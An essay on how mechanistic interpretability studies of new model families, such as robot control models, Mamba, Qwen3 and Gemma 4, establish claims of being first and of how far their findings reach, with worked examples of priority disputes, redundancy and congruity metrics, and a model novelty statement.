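Häon and colleagues made the broadest claim to priority in September 2025. They called their work "the first framework for interpreting and steering VLAs via their internal representations" and said they were the first to apply language-model interpretability techniques to large robot models. Earlier work weakens both claims. Li's paper, which appeared in May 2025 and was later revised, used the logit lens on π0 and steered the model through its residual stream. The probing study of OpenVLA came even earlier and also contradicts the second claim, if probing counts as mechanistic interpretability. Häon and colleagues cite neither paper. They can more plausibly claim to be the first to steer a VLA using neurons they had interpreted as words, and the first to try this on a physical robot. Elsewhere in the paper, they fairly describe the result as "one of the first"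 such controls.

In their workshop abstract, Grant and colleagues claim only the "first cross-architecture mechanistic study of multimodal fusion in VLAs". Häon and colleagues had already examined two VLAs, but they had not asked how VLAs combine images with instructions, and Li had intervened only on π0, so the claim seems fair to both. Grant and colleagues are less accurate when they credit Häon and colleagues with introducing the steering of VLAs through internal representations, since Li had done it before them.

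Wulff and Cangelosi make a narrower claim, that to their knowledge nobody had systematically examined how VLAs respond internally to different changes in language, or where in the action module this happens. The first half is reasonable if "systematically" refers to their graded set of changes, since Grant and colleagues had used missing, negated and swapped instructions but had not compared synonyms, general terms and directions layer by layer. The second half gives earlier work too little credit, because Grant and colleagues had already probed and patched the action experts and separated their role from that of the vision-language part. Wulff and Cangelosi cite that study and discuss how it relates to their own, but they call it concurrent even though it had appeared almost seven months earlier.

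## How a first study establishes novelty and scope

Whether researchers are right to claim the first study of robot control models, Mamba or diffusion language models depends on what counts as a new family and what kind of study they mean. How widely the findings apply is a separate question, because a first study can cover only one task and one checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights).

### Four kinds of new model family

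Strictly, a model family is a set of models that share an architecture and a training method. In practice, researchers call a family new for four different reasons, which cause different problems for their tools:

| What is new | Example | Problem for existing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Mamba | It has no attention heads or separate MLPs to examine |
| Training method | LLaDA and Dream | The parts are familiar, but the input changes as the model writes |
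| Data or output | Robot control models | A movement has no single correct token |
| Release | Qwen3, Gemma 4, gpt-oss-20b | Often none, since most tools run with few changes |

A model can be new in several ways. π0.5, for example, differs from a language model in both its output and its training method. A single series can also include more than one design. Alibaba's Qwen3 series has both dense models and mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs, so a finding about a dense Qwen3 model may not hold for the mixture-of-experts ones.

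New data can cause problems even if the architecture is familiar. *BatchTopK sparse autoencoder over BrainLM token activations*, the documentation for an anonymous submission, describes a dictionary of 4,096 features for BrainLM, a model trained on brain scans of people at rest. The researchers wanted to explain how BrainLM predicts a person's fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They set aside 280 of the 936 people before doing any interpretability work and trained the dictionary on the other 656. Holding out random scans would have been a weaker test, because scans of the same person are presumably similar. The researchers don't claim to be first, but their precaution would suit any first study of medical data.

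### What a new set of autoencoders adds

The easiest way to be first is to study a new release of a known architecture, because the code already exists. In September 2025, Andy Arditi published sparse autoencoders for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* (2025) lists dictionaries of about 131,000 features for the residual stream. They use a method that *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* had already tested on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. According to Neuronpedia's *Fall Update*, the site added automatic labels and examples of text that activates each feature, from chats and other writing. These resources make gpt-oss-20b much easier to study, but they aren't yet findings about the model.

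In the same update, Arditi and Chen report reproducing an earlier finding about "misaligned persona" features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Neither the method nor the models were new. We learn more about generality from a replication like this than from another dictionary, because the finding could have failed to reappear.

The main set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 4 is also more a resource than a study. *Gemma 4 SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) provides weights and a page for browsing the features, but no findings. These are Matryoshka autoencoders, in which smaller dictionaries sit inside larger ones. Chanin had already released autoencoders of this type for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 in *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*.

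It is hard to say who first trained autoencoders for Gemma 4. Neuronpedia's *gemma-4-e4b* (2026) dates its set to May 2026 and credits Decode Research, while Neuronpedia's *gemma-4-e2b* (2026) gives June and credits David Chanin. Others published their own sets. *gemma-loupe* covers all 35 layers of the small E2B model, and Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* covers all 60 layers of the 31-billion-parameter model. A claim to be first would have to specify the model's size, the layers and the date, which would make it too narrow to interest many readers.

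The most informative work on these sets is *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it* (Tawfeek, 2026), which applied the Decode Research autoencoders, trained on the base version of Gemma 4 E4B, to the instruction-tuned version. Their explained variance was about −1,008 at layer 7, −268 at layer 21 and −69 at layer 35. An autoencoder that always returned the average activation would score 0, and the squared error at layer 7 was about 1,009 times as large as that autoencoder's. After further training on about 25 million tokens per layer, all three autoencoders explained 81–87% of the variance.

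This finding bears on scope because a dictionary for one member of a family was useless for its closest relative until someone retrained it. In Dream, however, dictionaries from the base version worked almost unchanged in most of the tuned model. Researchers therefore have to test whether dictionaries transfer in each family.

Tawfeek also found that the original autoencoders' scores on the base model depended on the test text. They explained 87–89% of the variance on seven short texts, but only 19%, 75% and 79% at the three layers on about 262,000 tokens of longer text. Just 0.1% of tokens caused 56–88% of the squared error, and excluding them returned the scores to about 90%. The model card is one person's work, with one training run per layer and no measurement of how the reconstructions affect the model's predictions. Tawfeek states these limits and does not claim transfer to other fine-tuned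 versions.

### Beyond the artefact in Qwen Scope

Alibaba's Qwen Team tried hardest to show what a new set of autoencoders is useful for. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) released 14 groups of autoencoders covering every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The team used them to steer models, classify toxic text, create safety data and, during training, reduce unwanted behaviour such as switching languages mid-answer.

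Its most original idea is to use features to find out how repetitive a benchmark is. Let F(S) be the set of features that are active at the last token of at least one question in S. For a benchmark D with N questions, c_n is the average share of D's features that a random subset of n questions activates. The team defines

feature redundancy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / |F(D)|

where |F(D)| is the number of features the whole benchmark activates. Suppose four questions all activate the same two features. Every c_n is 1, so the redundancy is 4/2 = 2. If each question activates two features of its own, the c values are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the redundancy is 2.5/8, or about 0.31.

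The team compared this with a direct measure of redundancy, which is how well small random subsets of a benchmark preserve the ranking of 26 model checkpoints. The two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.85 across 17 benchmarks. This result is useful, but it is more about benchmarks than about Qwen. A comparison with a simpler measure, such as word overlap between questions, would make it more convincing.

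Some of the practical advice goes further than the evidence. The mathematics benchmark MATH activates 63% of the features that GSM8K activates, and the team suggests that anyone who uses MATH can drop GSM8K with little loss, although MATH misses the other 37%. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, feature overlap correlated with similarity in models' scores at 0.68, or 0.76 after a correction for general ability. These correlations are too weak to settle whether a particular benchmark can be dropped.

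The toxicity classifier labels a text as toxic if any of a few chosen features is active anywhere in it, a rule simple enough to check by hand. In English it achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.90. That score comes from the layer that did best on the test texts, so it is probably a little optimistic. An ordinary probe would be the natural baseline.

The abstract of *Qwen-Scope* doesn't claim to be first, and a claim to have trained the first autoencoders for Qwen3 would have been wrong. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (January 2026) had already described autoencoders for the Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The description is in an appendix to a study of reasoning, so a search for papers about autoencoders could easily miss it.

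Outsiders also can't fully reproduce Alibaba's set. The training data is proprietary, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes. That project instead used a public dataset to train autoencoders for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, and also covered the outputs of attention layers and MLPs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tests released autoencoders from several teams on the same text, reports that Alibaba discarded unusually large activations without specifying the threshold.

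### Taking a claim apart

"The first mechanistic interpretability study of X" combines claims about the family, the method, the question and the date. Making each part explicit shows what would refute it:

| Part | Example of a claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Family | First study of circuits in any state-space model | An earlier circuit study of an older state-space model, even if nobody had studied Mamba |
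| Method | First use of activation patching on X | An earlier paper that swapped activations and called it causal tracing |
| Question | First explanation of how X recalls facts | An earlier explanation that used a different method |
| Date | First as of March 2026 | Work that met the other conditions and was public before then |

The claim must also specify which sense of "mechanistic" it uses, because an earlier probing study refutes it only in the broad technical sense.

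Researchers can always make a claim to be first true by adding enough conditions, because fewer earlier works will meet them all. "The first BatchTopK autoencoder with 131,000 features for layer 11 of gpt-oss-20b" might be true, but it wouldn't show whether the work was worth doing. A condition belongs in the claim if changing it could change the study's findings. In a study of induction, "without attention heads" is such a condition, but the width of the dictionary probably isn't.

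The search for counterexamples has to go beyond the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". Barez and colleagues note that researchers in language and in computer vision asked related questions, and sometimes used similar techniques, but often treated their work as separate fields. Sparse autoencoders themselves descend from research on sparse coding in the 1990s. A reasonable search has these steps:

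1. Write down the family, method, question and date, along with the definition of "mechanistic".
2. Search for the names of individual models and their predecessors together with older or neighbouring terms, such as probing, attention visualisation, neuron analysis, dictionary learning, causal tracing, knowledge editing and steering.
3. Look through the papers that cite the one that introduced the model, since most studies of its internals should do so.
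4. Check model repositories, Neuronpedia and blogs. The logit lens first appeared in a blog post, and Kruger announced the Gemma 4 autoencoders on a personal site.
5. Compare the first public versions of preprints, because authors may add a result in a later revision.
6. Repeat the search just before publication and record its date.

Researchers write "to our knowledge" because even a careful search can miss earlier work. The phrase is more informative if they also say where they searched. When two teams publish within a few weeks of each other, it is fairest to call the work concurrent and give both dates. Independent discovery also makes a finding more credible, as with Mamba's off-by-one pattern.

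### The "first ever detailed look"

In May 2024, Anthropic announced its study of Claude 3 Sonnet in the post *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, which described the work as "the first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model". This description specifies the model family ("modern, production-grade" language models), the method (a "detailed look") and the period ("ever", meaning all time up to the post), but not the research question.

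One possible counterexample is BERT, a language model that Google had used in its search engine since 2019. Researchers had studied BERT's internals so thoroughly that the work became known as "BERTology", and Barez and colleagues include it in their history of the field. Anthropic could reply that BERT was neither large nor modern by 2024, or that the earlier studies weren't detailed enough. The announcement doesn't define "large", "modern" or "detailed", so a defender can exclude almost any earlier work, which makes the claim nearly impossible to refute.

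A more precise claim would be that Anthropic was the first to publish features extracted from a commercial language model with a sparse autoencoder. An earlier publication of such features from any commercial model would refute this. The exact date matters because OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 in the same year.

Anthropic was more careful about the study's scope than about who was first. In the same post, it acknowledged that others had already applied similar techniques to models larger than the toy one in its 2023 study. It also explained that the new features came from the middle layer and were a small subset of what the model had learned, and that it had yet to find the circuits that use them.

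News coverage sometimes dropped the qualifications. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) put the claim in quotation marks, attributed it to the company and warned that researchers may have to catalogue each model's features separately. Tawfeek's results for Gemma 4 suggest that this can be necessary even for two versions of one model. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Researchers Announce Breakthrough in AI Audit Capabilities* (2024) repeated the claim as fact and changed "large language model" to "AI system", which extended the claim to every kind of AI in commercial use, including image classifiers.

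Outsiders also could not repeat the work on the same model. Google DeepMind released open autoencoders for Gemma 2 a few months later, and *Gemma Scope* (2024) gave as a reason that dictionaries for proprietary models are harder for other researchers to build on.

### From one checkpoint to a family

A first study usually starts with a single checkpoint because that is all the researchers have time for. This is enough to establish that something happens in that model. Broader claims need more evidence:

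| What the researchers tested | What they can claim |
|---|---|
| One checkpoint on one task | This checkpoint does this task in the way described |
| The same checkpoint, with new seeds and settings for the analysis | The finding isn't an accident of one dictionary or search |
| Several training runs of the same model | This design and training data tend to produce the mechanism |
| Several sizes, including base and tuned versions | The mechanism is common in the family |
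| A matched model from a known family | The difference is likely to come from what makes the family new |

Repeating the analysis with a new seed takes the least effort, but researchers have to compare the features themselves as well as their scores. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder for Qwen3-8B trained on 1% of the full data budget recovered 98.4% of the model's loss, compared with 98.9% for one trained on the full budget, and their features were about equally easy to describe. According to the paper's subtitle, functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that features will reproduce.

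*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how to widen the scope of a finding in a controlled way. The researchers first tested a more compact kind of autoencoder on Pythia models, then repeated the work on Qwen2.5-3B, using two layers, three seeds, and the same amount of training and test data. They compared their method with a full-size ordinary autoencoder and with smaller ones with the same number of parameters as theirs. They leave open whether the results hold for models with 7 billion parameters or more, and whether the instability they saw between seeds in Qwen's deep layers occurs in other families.

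Testing more members of a family helps most when they differ in ways that might matter. Results from three models of neighbouring sizes from one developer are weaker evidence about the family than results from a small base model and a large tuned one. For example, testing only π0.5 would not have shown how differently GR00T behaves when given activations from another task.

A matched control is harder to obtain because few developers train two architectures on the same data. The comparison of Mamba with Pythia used models trained on the same data, and it included a second Pythia model to show what score to expect when the architecture stays the same.

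### Testing whether two models share an explanation

Similar features don't prove that two models use the same algorithm. In March 2026, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, proposed a test that doesn't require anyone to describe the algorithm first. They start from the principle that two explanations are equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can list every such model, so they generate a sample:

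1. Take the first model and change components that don't affect the task. This produces new versions that work differently in detail but should still use the same algorithm. Do the same for the second model.
2. Check whether one version of the first model has activations closer to those of another version of the same model than to those of a version of the second. Score 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.
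3. Repeat the comparison starting from the second model.
4. Do this for n rounds and add up the scores to get s.

Closeness here means how accurately a linear formula can convert one model's activations into the other's, in both directions. The final score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten rounds contain 20 comparisons. If a version is closer to its own sibling in all 20, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0, so the models are easy to tell apart. If it is closer in 11, s/n is 1.1 and the congruity is 0.9. It is then hard to tell from the activations which model a version came from, as one would expect if the two models share an algorithm.

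Sun and Toneva first tried the method on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two count to find duplicates. They turned each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it, all with at least 96% accuracy. Models with the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

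Sun and Toneva then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on the Mary and John task. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 small and medium share a circuit, and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Using ten versions of each model and 200 sentences, Sun and Toneva measured an average congruity of 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The Pythia models they mention range from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so an explanation of a small model may sometimes apply to one many times its size. But Pythia-160M was unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 medium, as was Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small, and the researchers can only guess why.

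The same test can compare two tasks in one model. GPT-2's prediction of ordinary text had a congruity of 0.48 with its identification of parts of speech. The score was higher when the next token was a closing bracket or sentence-ending punctuation, perhaps because predicting these tokens depends mostly on grammar.

For a first study, the main drawback is that step 1 requires knowing which components don't matter for the task, which in practice means finding a circuit first. For the Mary and John task, Sun and Toneva took the circuits from the same earlier studies that had reported the difference between the families, so their result is not fully independent of those studies. The test with six known programs doesn't have this problem, but it uses models much simpler than any real language model. All their experiments used transformers, so nobody yet knows how well the score would work for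 a comparison with Mamba.

Sun and Toneva also prove limits on what we can infer from activations. A large difference between two models' activations implies different algorithms, after allowing for differences in their outputs and for how sensitive the activations are to small changes in the circuit. A small difference is good evidence of a shared algorithm only if models can't vary much in how they carry out each algorithm. They write that, to their knowledge, these guarantees are the first to relate a model's interpretations, circuits and representations. This is a good example of a claim to be first because an earlier theorem connecting all three would clearly refute it.

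### Whether first studies are worth doing

The best reason to study a new model family is that work on one family can't show which findings are general. Until researchers examined Mamba, which has no attention heads, they couldn't rule out that induction depended on them. Interpretability tools also need to be tested across families, since averaging activations over tokens was harmless in some robot control models but ruinous in others.

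Finding interpretable features in a new model adds little new knowledge, mainly because some methods produce a result whatever the model is like. An autoencoder always returns a dictionary, and another model can describe many of the dictionary's features even when the autoencoder was trained on a network with random weights.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that a new family shares a known mechanism. If it does, the planned experiment will succeed with probability 0.95, and if it doesn't, with probability 0.90. Success then raises the team's confidence only to

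(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 51%

Suppose a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and a stricter experiment would succeed with probability 0.80 if the claim is true and 0.10 if it is false. Success would then raise the claim's probability to 89%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a causal test that could easily have failed is much more informative than another set of labelled features.

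A new dictionary can still be useful as a resource. Tawfeek found that the Gemma 4 autoencoders didn't transfer, which was possible only because someone had published them. But a resource should be judged by its quality, documentation and openness, which hardly depend on who was first. If researchers get more credit for being first than for being right, they have a reason to claim to be first on ever narrower topics and to neglect replications like Arditi and Chen's.

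### A model statement

For an invented family of models called Delta, a good statement of novelty and scope might read:

> As of 1 March 2026, we know of no earlier study that used activation patching to study how a Delta model identifies indirect objects. We searched for the names of all Delta models together with "probing", "causal tracing", "dictionary learning" and "steering", and checked the papers that cite the original Delta paper. The closest earlier work trained probes for this task but did not change the activations. Our circuit describes the base models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters on 12 sentence templates. We found it in all three training runs of the smaller model. A transformer of the same size, trained on the same text, used a different circuit when we analysed it in the same way. We have not tested larger models, instruction-tuned models or naturally occurring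 text.
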